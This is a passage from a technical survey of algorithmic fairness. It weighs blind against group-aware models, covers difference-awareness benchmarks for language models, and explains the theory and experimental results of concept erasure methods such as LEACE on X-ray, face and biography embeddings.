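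That favourable result depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 65%, the blind model accepts all 200 applicants, while the aware model rejects the 20 people in A with a gap, eight of whom would have succeeded. If A is the disadvantaged group, the aware model has hurt it. The number of jobs matters too. If there are only 120 jobs and the aware employer fills them at random from the 180 applicants with an 80% chance of success, about 53 people from A get jobs, compared with 80 under the blind model. The employer gains nothing, because the expected number of successes is 96 either way.

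The aware model also treats people with identical records differently. An applicant in A with a gap can be rejected while someone in B with the same record gets the job. This would usually violate counterfactual fairness too, since the model would have given the same applicant a higher estimate as a member of B. The critics of blindness therefore disagree about what should replace it.

Dwork and colleagues' definition of fairness shows where this conflict comes from. It requires a public measure $d(x, y)$ of how different two people are for the task at hand, and a decision rule $M$ that assigns probabilities to outcomes. The rule is fair if $D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$ for every pair, where $D$ measures the difference between two people's probabilities. If $d$ is based on records, the two applicants with gaps are identical and the aware model is unfair, but if $d$ is based on chances of success,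 they are far apart and the model may treat them differently. We therefore can't say which model treats individuals equally until someone has decided what makes two individuals alike, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their approach.

### Replies from the defenders of blindness

A system that is given a person's group can use it to discriminate openly. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) accepts this danger but attributes it to the people who build algorithms, and argues for safeguards against their biases. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues use an economic model to argue that, where the builders may be prejudiced, regulators should require disclosure of the algorithm but otherwise leave its training unrestricted. This is a good policy where a regulator can compel disclosure and has the staff to examine what is disclosed.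 Elsewhere, a ban on using the attribute may be easier to enforce, although other variables can still act as proxies for it.

Group estimates can also be wrong. Suppose the true success rate for people from A with a career gap is 80%. If an employer has hired only five of them, there is about a 6% chance that two or fewer will succeed, which would lead the employer to estimate the rate at 40% or less. An employer that estimates rates for dozens of small subgroups will make several such mistakes.

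Prejudice in the records is worse, because more data will not correct it. Suppose the people in A with a gap actually succeed 80% of the time, but their managers mark half of the successes as failures. The aware model would learn the managers' 40% rate and apply it to the very group they had wronged. The blind model would spread the error over everyone with a gap. This would protect the 20 applicants in A if the threshold were 65%, but at 75% the 60 in B would be rejected too.

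A third reply is to use the attribute only in the audit. Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor can test a classifier for fairness using data that the classifier never receives. In the career gap case, an auditor with group labels would find that the blind model accepts 80% of A and only 40% of B, and could look for the cause. Perhaps most people in B had taken parental leave, while those in A had been dismissed. Recording the reason for each career gap would then remove the error without giving the model anyone's group. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) proposes a way to detect bias in models that do not use sensitive data, for sectors such as finance and health care where rules may forbid its use.

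This is the best of the three replies because it keeps most of the benefits of blindness and still exposes the mistakes that blindness causes. It reduces privacy somewhat, because the auditor needs the labels, and it works only if somebody can find a better feature.

### Blind models that aim for equal outcomes

Some designers have tried to get the same result automatically. They give the training algorithm the group labels and set it to equalise acceptance rates, but the finished model makes its decisions without the labels. To show what can go wrong, Lipton and colleagues invented 2,000 job candidates and a past employer who had hired on experience alone. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5. The data also included hair length, which was longer on average for women and irrelevant to the job.

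The trained model almost equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less. The model never received anyone's sex, but it treated people according to how female their records looked.

They repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The faculty had accepted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added artificial bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other details in the applications revealed little about gender (a classifier using them to predict it reached an AUC of only 0.59). Even so, training for equal outcomes tended to move applicants whose other details resembled men's towards rejection. Although the correction was meant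 to help women, five of the 43 applicants it newly rejected were women.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for a given degree of equality between the groups' acceptance rates, the most accurate rule sets a separate threshold for each group. Their proof assumes perfect knowledge of the probabilities, which no employer has. In the admissions data, the blind method could raise women's acceptance rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to about 100% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. With separate thresholds, a stronger applicant also never lost out to a weaker one of the same sex. Many people would call separate thresholds discrimination, and anti-discrimination law may forbid them.

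A blind model's hidden preferences can also change what people do. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model could equalise admissions between men and women by favouring subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. This would put women who had chosen machine learning at a disadvantage.

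### Difference awareness

All these examples involve selecting people for something scarce. A general-purpose language model also answers questions, and sometimes the right answer treats groups differently. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. In one of their questions, a shop bans headwear at work, and the model has to answer whether the shop might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the cap, because US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

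Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They then wrote eight of their own. Four are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts, and four are normative, with answers that depend on stated values. Each has 1,000 questions where groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated alike.

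If a model picks the right group on $c$ questions of the first kind and wrongly singles out a group on $w$ questions of the second kind, its DiffAware score is $c/1000$ and its CtxtAware score is $c/(c+w)$. CtxtAware falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing gives one third on both scores.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its DiffAware score in nearly every case, and models even withdrew correct statements that women were over-represented in an occupation. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

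More recent models show a similar pattern. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on samples of the questions in 22 formats, which differed only in details such as whether the options were lettered or numbered. The table gives the lowest and highest scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across those formats.

| Benchmark | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
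|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.22–0.37 |
| Occupational statistics | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| US law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.54–0.78 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 |

On harmful assumptions, the model seldom agreed that a stereotyped guess about one group was worse than the same guess about another, but when it did draw a distinction, it was nearly always right to. The ranges also show how much the format affects scores. For half of the model and benchmark pairs that Tang and colleagues tested, format explained at least 90% of the variation in DiffAware, so a small difference between two models on these tests means little.

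A low score on the normative benchmarks may also reflect disagreement with their values. On one of them, a principled opponent of affirmative action would be marked wrong for opposing a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are under-represented. Wang and colleagues expect some users to reject these values, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. The questions on law are better evidence that blindness causes errors, because people can answer them correctly even if they dislike the law.

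The models may hold the relevant distinctions but fail to apply them. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked ten models whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, then asked for an answer. Across four normative benchmarks, this gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark pairs. The researchers also looked for neurons in seven open models whose activity changed when the prompt supplied the label "equal" or "different". When the prompt had no label, the neurons linked to equal treatment were more active than those linked to different treatment in over 70% of situations in six of the seven models.

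Zhang and colleagues conclude that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Their evidence fits that explanation but also allows a more mundane one. Llama-3-8B answered yes at least 98.9% of the time when asked whether a situation called for different treatment, although yes was correct only half the time. On two of the four benchmarks, replacing the models' first answers with correct or deliberately wrong ones hardly affected the final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from nudging the models to single out a group, which Wang and colleagues had already found to raise DiffAware. The neurons may also partly encode the label in the prompt, since the two versions differed only in that label.

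### From a column to a representation

Tabular data has a column for the attribute that can be deleted, but a language model's training text does not. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that unstructured training data and limited transparency make fairness through unawareness impossible for language models. The nearest equivalent is to remove the attribute from the model's activations. This is more ambitious than deleting a column because it aims to remove the model's guess at the attribute as well as the recorded value ($g(x)$ and $z$ in the notation of Lipton and colleagues). The classic objection to blindness, that proxies reveal the deleted attribute, therefore becomes an argument for removing the representation, provided that the removal is thorough.

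In the red car example, the insurer needed to know the driver's race to cancel its effect on the choice of car. A language model may need to represent a group for the same reason. For example, a model that grades essays has to recognise African American English to avoid marking its features as mistakes. There is no theoretical reason to assume that a model that encodes an attribute is less fair than one that doesn't.

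The career gap argument applies less well to a chatbot that screens résumés. The aware employer had measured success rates for each group, which the chatbot usually lacks. Its associations with a group come from what people have written, including stereotypes like those Marin-Llobet and colleagues found for faceless florists. Blindness is therefore easier to defend here than in the table. Awareness could help more in a model trained on real outcomes, such as medical diagnoses, though Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely reduced the accuracy of chest X-ray classifiers.

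The arguments from privacy and contested categories are stronger against a model's internal representation of race than against a recorded column. The column often holds what people chose to report, whereas the representation holds a guess that they never agreed to and cannot correct. The argument about preventing misuse is harder to judge. A general-purpose model has many users whom its developer cannot vet, which is a reason to remove the attribute, but nobody can verify the removal by reading a list of inputs. A determined user who has the original text could also use a different model to infer the attribute.

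Removing information about a sensitive attribute from a representation can lead a model to treat similar people differently, just as training for equal outcomes did. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) measures this effect as the probability that two randomly chosen people are treated more differently than the difference between them warrants.

The largest change is that one model serves many tasks. A bank that deletes a column from its data affects only its own loans, but a developer that removes a representation makes the choice for every employer, hospital and forum that uses the model. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* argues that no general-purpose model can be fair in all these settings, because different uses and populations have different requirements. It adds that a system built from fair parts may still be unfair.

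The conflict would be smaller if developers could remove a model's inferences about individuals without removing its information about groups. A model could store the fact that a hijab is religious dress without inferring the religion of everyone whose résumé it processes. Experiments would have to show whether the two can be separated inside a network. A company could also limit the removal to one task. It could edit activations while the model screens résumés, as Karvonen and Marks did, and leave them alone when the model answers a question about headscarves at work.

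## Theory: what erasure can and cannot guarantee

Concept erasure changes a model's representations to stop anyone from reading a chosen attribute from them. Researchers have proved that it can completely block simple probes. They have also proved that removing an attribute completely also removes information useful for prediction whenever the attribute is correlated with the prediction target, and that the attribute can still be recovered from some erased representations that pass the usual tests.

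### Linear guardedness

Training a linear probe means finding the weights that minimise its loss, a score that penalises wrong and overconfident guesses. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) calls a representation linearly guarded when no linear probe can get a lower average loss than a constant guess, which ignores the representation. The definition covers every convex loss, including those researchers normally use to train probes.

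They prove that this is equivalent to a condition that is much easier to check, namely that all groups have the same average representation. For a representation $X$ and an attribute $A$ with two values, the condition is:

$$E[X \mid A=1] = E[X \mid A=0]$$

If every group has the same average representation, a linear probe does no better than a constant guess under any convex loss. With such a loss, replacing each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for that person's group never increases the average loss. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's average representation. That representation is the same for every group, so the replacement gives everyone the same prediction, which is a constant guess.

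The proof in the other direction assumes that the two groups' averages differ and starts from the best constant guess. Adding a weight along the line between the averages raises the predictions for one group relative to the other. If the weight is small enough and points in the right direction, it always lowers the usual loss for training classifiers, so a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess.

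With two groups, their averages differ along one direction, so an eraser has to remove only one dimension from a representation that may have thousands.

### How LEACE works

There are many ways to make two averages equal, including setting every representation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

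The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the overall average, $\mu$, from the representation $x$.
2. Multiply by $W$, the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction.
3. Apply $P$, which keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the groups' averages.
4. Multiply by $W^{+}$, which undoes the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from $x$.

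Suppose a representation has two entries. Each averages 0 overall and has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. The groups differ on average only in the first entry. Plain ablation sets that entry to 0, whereas LEACE sets it to half of the second entry, the best linear estimate of the first entry from the second. Both edits make the groups' averages equal, but the average squared change is 2 for ablation and 1.5 for LEACE.

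Somebody has to label the data used to fit the eraser, but as *LEACE* notes, the fitted formula then works on new data without labels. The guarantee does not carry over exactly, because the group averages in any sample differ slightly from those in the next. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a rough upper estimate of what a linear probe could still achieve on new data. For $d$ entries, $n$ fitting examples and a group that makes up a share $p$ of them, it is:

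$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. With 768 entries and 100,000 examples split evenly between two groups, the estimate is about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the group makes up only 1% of the examples, the estimate rises to about 0.73. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, unless the developer collects many more labelled examples of them.

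### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose a representation is a single number. It is always 0 for people in group 0, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for people in group 1. Both groups average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But squaring the number gives 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1, which reveals the group perfectly. A small neural network can easily learn an equivalent function.

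Even a linear score can treat these groups differently. An employer who shortlists everyone with a number above 0.5 would take half of group 1 and nobody from group 0. Guardedness equalises the groups' average scores, but a shortlist depends on how many people in each group are above the cut-off.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that a stricter condition, based on accuracy rather than loss, limits this problem. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats a constant guess at predicting the group by more than $\varepsilon$ in accuracy, then any linear yes-or-no classifier's acceptance rates for the two groups differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example, the cut-off identifies the group correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. So $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, and the acceptance rates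 can differ by up to 50 percentage points, which is the actual difference in the example.

Classifiers with more than two labels can leak more. Ravfogel and colleagues describe four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane. One group occupies the top right and bottom left, and the other occupies the remaining two. A linear probe learns nothing about the group from this arrangement. But a classifier that computes four weighted sums and picks the largest can give each quarter its own label, which reveals the group.

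They tested this on short biographies represented by BERT, an older language model. After erasing gender, linear probes were at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority gender. But when they trained a classifier to produce labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. The labels had no other meaning, so the experiment shows what a determined attacker could build, and an ordinary classifier of professions might leak much less. The result still weakens others' argument that a language model's linear output layer cannot recover a linearly erased attribute. That layer scores every possible next word, and choosing a word from those scores is not a linear step.

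The layers after an edit are also nonlinear, and they can recreate a difference in averages that LEACE has removed. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting it each time to activations that the earlier edits have changed. This restores linear guardedness at each layer but leaves any nonlinear traces in place. They also suggest using the procedure during training, but acknowledge that a model might then learn to represent the attribute entirely nonlinearly.

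They also conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do give sufficient conditions for complete nonlinear erasure. One is that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the attribute, which they admit is an idealisation. This condition fits ethnicity poorly, because ethnicity correlates with dialect, neighbourhood and much else that a model may need.

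### When the attribute is correlated with the task

He and colleagues study this correlation in a setting where the permitted use is clear. A hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train a detector for pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and the hospital does not want the embeddings to reveal who has had one. The diagnosis is the task label, $Y$, and the tube is the sensitive attribute, $A$.

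Anyone who learns that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that the patient probably has a tube. He and colleagues call this imputation, and the hospital cannot prevent it if it wants recipients to make the diagnosis. The embedding may also help someone tell which patients with the same diagnosis have tubes. This is conditional leakage, the part the hospital would want to remove.

The strength of the association is the difference between two proportions:

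$$\beta = \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

Suppose 80% of patients with tubes have pneumothorax, compared with 20% of the others, so $\beta$ is 0.6. Pick one patient with a tube and one without, and guess that the patient with pneumothorax has the tube. The guess is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and wrong with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The remaining 32% of pairs have the same diagnosis and count as half right, which gives an AUC of $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80$. The general formula for the best AUC that the task label alone allows is:

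$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. If the embeddings contain nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, no attacker can exceed it, so exceeding it proves conditional leakage. Leakage is still possible when an attack stays below the ceiling, because a poor attacker can miss information that is there.

### Why the two kinds of protection conflict

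A linear classifier trained on the embeddings gives each X-ray a score, $s$, for pneumothorax. If there is no conditional leakage, the average score depends only on the diagnosis. Call it $g_1$ for patients with pneumothorax and $g_0$ for everyone else. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with tubes who have pneumothorax, and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without tubes. The average score is then $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0)$ for patients with tubes and $g_0 + \pi_0(g_1 - g_0)$ for the rest. Subtracting one from the other gives:

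$$E[s \mid A=1] - E[s \mid A=0] = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0) = \beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Either $\beta$ is zero, so the tube and the diagnosis are unrelated, or $g_1$ equals $g_0$, so the average score is the same for sick and healthy patients. When the attribute and the task are associated, an eraser that equalises the overall averages must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave conditional leakage.

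Suppose that before erasure the average score is 10 for patients with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. With the proportions above, patients with tubes average 8 and patients without tubes average 2. One way to equalise these averages is to lower every tube patient's score by 3 and raise everyone else's by 3, which produces these scores:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
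| Pneumothorax | 7 | 13 |
| No pneumothorax | −3 | 3 |

Both columns now average 5. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube, which they couldn't do before. Diagnosis is also harder in the most common comparison, between a sick patient with a tube and a healthy one without, because the gap between their scores has shrunk from 10 points to 4.

A more sophisticated eraser cannot avoid this. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) extends LEACE to also preserve the covariance between the representation and the task label. As He and colleagues point out, this keeps the linear task signal, so by the same equation it must keep conditional leakage too. They also prove a version of the conflict for complete, nonlinear erasure. If an embedding is fully independent of the attribute, and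 the attribute is associated with the task, any score that helps with the task must be related to the attribute among people with the same task label.

### Tests on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 showed a pneumothorax, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 showed both. These counts make $\beta$ about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays. The figures in the table are AUCs on patients whose X-rays the researchers had not used to fit the eraser. The attacker was either a linear classifier or a small neural network, whichever did better in validation.

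| Task | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnose pneumothorax with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnose pneumothorax with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings would pass two common audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and an attacker who sees only the embedding reaches 0.804, below what the diagnosis alone would allow. But an attacker can often tell which of two patients with the same diagnosis has a tube.

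Linear classifiers also became much worse at diagnosis, especially for treated pneumothorax, as the theory predicts. The AUC for telling treated pneumothorax from X-rays with neither condition dropped from about 0.95 to 0.61, while for untreated pneumothorax it dropped from 0.89 to 0.81. Part of the original accuracy came from using the tube as a shortcut, so not all of the drop was a loss of medical information. The neural network's accuracy barely fell, because the network could use nonlinear traces that LEACE does not remove.

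The table's last column shows an eraser that He and colleagues designed to avoid the conflict. It equalises the averages of patients with and without tubes separately among patients with pneumothorax and among patients without it, rather than across all patients. This removes at most two directions. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply one fixed formula to every embedding without knowing the diagnosis. By design, the eraser leaves the overall difference that follows from the diagnosis, so an audit of the embedding alone would misleadingly make it look leakier than LEACE. It allowed about as much conditional leakage as LEACE and reduced the linear classifier's loss of accuracy by 76%.

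Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, so the theorem about linear scores does not explain it. To isolate the predicted effect, He and colleagues refitted both erasers on the embeddings that the hospital would release, which removed the sampling error. After LEACE, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with it. After task-conditional erasure, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict exists, but it accounts for only a small part of what an attacker can learn here. The test covers a single pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 cases with a tube but no pneumothorax.

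For a broader test, the researchers used CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with labels such as "smiling", "heavy makeup" and "chubby". They formed 85 pairs of labels, treated one label in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute, and ran the test with four image models. The association between the two labels in a pair ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

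LEACE left between 91% and 97% of the conditional leakage in place. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so the main reason must again be that neural networks can recover information that linear probes cannot. On new photographs, linear attackers without access to the task label scored between 0.54 and 0.55, and neural networks scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

For the third of pairs with the strongest association (highest $|\beta|$), the task-conditional eraser restored about two thirds of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE in comparisons between people who differed on the sensitive attribute. For weakly associated pairs it was slightly worse than LEACE, and across all 85 pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers could also predict the accuracy loss from LEACE using the original embeddings, with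 an average error of about 0.003, so a developer could estimate the loss before deciding whether to erase an attribute.

### Subtracting each group's average

An organisation that knows everyone's attribute might simply subtract each group's average from its members' embeddings. This can make the embeddings leak much more about the attribute, even though *LEACE* proves that, apart from a constant shift, it is the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness when every label is available.

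For example, an embedding might consist only of the diagnosis, coded as 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise. As before, 80% of patients with tubes and 20% of patients without them have pneumothorax. Subtracting the group averages gives patients with tubes 0.2 if they have pneumothorax and −0.8 if they don't. Patients without tubes get 0.8 and −0.2. The embedding now has four distinct values, each of which identifies both the diagnosis and the treatment, whereas before it revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

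The same thing happened with the X-rays. He and colleagues tested a published method of this kind, meant to protect patients' privacy, on the embeddings of three models. In all three cases, a neural network given the diagnosis was better at detecting tubes after the method was applied, with AUC rising by 0.07 to 0.14.

### Whose task counts as permitted

Task-conditional erasure requires someone to decide which task is legitimate. This is straightforward for a hospital that shares embeddings for one diagnosis. In hiring, the task label might be past managers' decisions. If those managers were prejudiced, the eraser would preserve the association between race and their decisions, because that association counts as part of the task. LEACE would remove the linear part of the association. Predictions would then match the managers' decisions less closely, which might be an improvement.

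A general-purpose model has no single task to condition on, and its developer cannot fit a separate eraser for uses nobody has thought of yet. An employer or hospital that knows the task could erase the attribute at the point of use, but this does not protect people from a user who has the original embeddings.

Removing one attribute may also leave others exposed. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) proves that, where the task labels are inherently uncertain, any representation that is useful for the task must also leak information about some other attribute, however the developer trains the model. A hospital can choose which attributes to protect, but it cannot share a useful representation that protects all of them.

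### The cost of complete erasure

Information theory puts a limit on how much can survive a perfect erasure. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, define an erasure as perfect when the new representation, $X'$, has no mutual information with the attribute, meaning that not even an ideal probe could learn anything from it. They prove that the information it keeps about the original is then at most:

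$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid A)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once the attribute is known. In their example, a representation takes four equally likely values, two for each group, so it holds two bits of information. One bit identifies the group, and a perfect eraser can keep the other by mapping each group's two values to the same two outputs. Every bit an eraser keeps beyond the limit leaks at least one bit about the attribute.

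An eraser can reach the limit if the groups have the same pattern of probabilities. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. Suppose one group's two values are equally common, while the other group's two values occur 90% and 10% of the time. To make both groups look evenly split, the eraser would have to choose four in nine people with the 90% value at random and give them the other output. The researchers assume that the representation has finitely many possible values with known probabilities. A developer has to estimate these from samples, which is difficult when the representation has thousands of dimensions.

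The measure of information also does not depend on what the values mean, so in the four-value example any pairing of one group's values with the other's scores equally well. If the values recorded whether a job applicant was experienced, the erased representation could use the same output for experienced applicants in one group and inexperienced applicants in the other. It would reach the theoretical limit but be useless for fair hiring. Developers therefore also need to measure how well people can use the information that remains. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) does this by tracking usefulness throughout a nonlinear erasure.

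Complete erasure also limits accuracy when an outcome is more common in one group. If a representation contains no trace of the attribute, a classifier that uses only that representation must predict the outcome for the same share, $r$, of each group. In the 1994 US census data that Zhao and Gordon (2019) used in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. A classifier that predicts this income for a share $r$ of each group must be wrong about at least $|0.310 - r|$ of the men and $|0.113 - r|$ of the women. Whatever $r$ is, these two error rates add up to at least $0.310 - 0.113 = 0.197$. Zhao and Gordon prove that, in general, the groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference between their true rates.

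This rules out a perfect classifier, but real classifiers are seldom close to perfect. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income and penalised it when a second network correctly guessed a person's gender from the first network's internal representation. Without the penalty, the error rates for men and women already added up to 0.275, well above the theoretical minimum.

| Strength of penalty | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference in predicted high earners |
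|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 2.8 points |

A moderate penalty removed most of the difference between men and women and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. Trying to remove the last traces of gender with a penalty ten times stronger achieved little more and seriously reduced accuracy.

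Zhao and Gordon also prove that removing group differences can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In the census data, the gap between the error rates for men and women only fell from 11.5 percentage points without the penalty to 11.2 with the strongest one. The network became almost equally likely to predict a high income for men and women, but was still wrong about men much more often.

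## Laboratory tests of erasure on stored embeddings

Researchers usually test concept erasure on saved embeddings, which lets them try many erasers without running the model again. Some businesses could also apply erasure to saved embeddings. For example, a recruitment site could erase gender from its embeddings before its search and ranking programs use them.

A standard test is Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. It has about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender label inferred from the pronouns. A typical experiment has five steps:

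1. Run each biography through a frozen language model, often BERT, and save the embedding.
2. Fit the eraser on a training set, using the gender labels.
3. Apply the eraser to every embedding.
4. Train a new probe to predict gender from the erased embeddings, and test it on biographies it has not seen.
5. Train a classifier to predict occupation from the same embeddings, and compare its accuracy with the accuracy before erasure.

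About 54% of the biographies are of men, so a gender probe that scores 54% does no better than always guessing "man". An eraser could reduce the probe to that score by setting every embedding to zero, but this would also destroy the information about occupation. The gender score should therefore be read alongside the 54% baseline and the occupation score.

### Early methods left the information behind

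The probe in step 4 has to be new because training against one classifier can stop that classifier from predicting an attribute without removing the attribute from the representation. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg reported this in 2018. They studied adversarial training, the approach that Zhao and Gordon used on census data, which penalises a network whenever a second network, the adversary, predicts the attribute from the first network's representation. By the end of training on tweets, the adversary did no better than chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, that classifier predicted the attribute well above chance.

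In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found a similar problem in word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. Popular debiasing methods had removed the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most associated with men in the original vectors and the 500 most associated with women, then used a clustering program to sort their debiased vectors into two groups. For one method, the groups matched the original gender association for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher".

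In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove the signal more thoroughly with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats the process on what is left until linear probes can no longer predict the attribute. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022) points out that INLP's developers showed a simple nonlinear classifier could still predict it with high accuracy. LEACE later blocked linear probes in a single step, but it has the same weakness against nonlinear ones.

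### Preserving the link with the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* extends LEACE with a method called SPLINCE (originally SPLICE). SPLINCE removes the same direction as LEACE but stores the remaining information differently. In the earlier example of a two-entry embedding, where the groups' averages differ only in the first entry, LEACE replaces the first entry with half of the second. SPLINCE replaces it with the multiple of the second entry that keeps each entry's covariance with the task label unchanged. If the two entries have the same covariance with the label, that multiple is 1.

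Either way, the erased embedding contains only the information in the second entry. A linear classifier trained from scratch can make the same predictions from both versions by adjusting its weights, unless its training penalises large weights. SPLINCE is therefore more likely to help a company that already has an occupation classifier and wants to use it on erased embeddings without retraining it.

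### Matching whole distributions

LEACE gives men and women the same average embedding. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the two whole distributions the same. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a smaller set of dimensions in which men's and women's embeddings are hard to tell apart, and discards the rest. To measure the remaining difference, it compares pairs of people:

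$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(m,m')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(m,w)]$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the embeddings of two randomly chosen men, $w$ and $w'$ are those of two randomly chosen women, and $k$ is a similarity score that falls towards zero as two embeddings move apart. If men resemble other men more than they resemble women, the result is above zero. With the similarity score that LEOPARD uses, the result is zero only when the men's and women's embeddings have identical distributions.

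The user chooses how many of BERT's 768 dimensions to keep. The table gives results on Bias in Bios for the version that applies LEACE first. KRaM and FaRM are earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the embeddings of people of the same gender.

| Embeddings | Gender probe | Occupation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 53.5% | 33.5% |
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
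| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |

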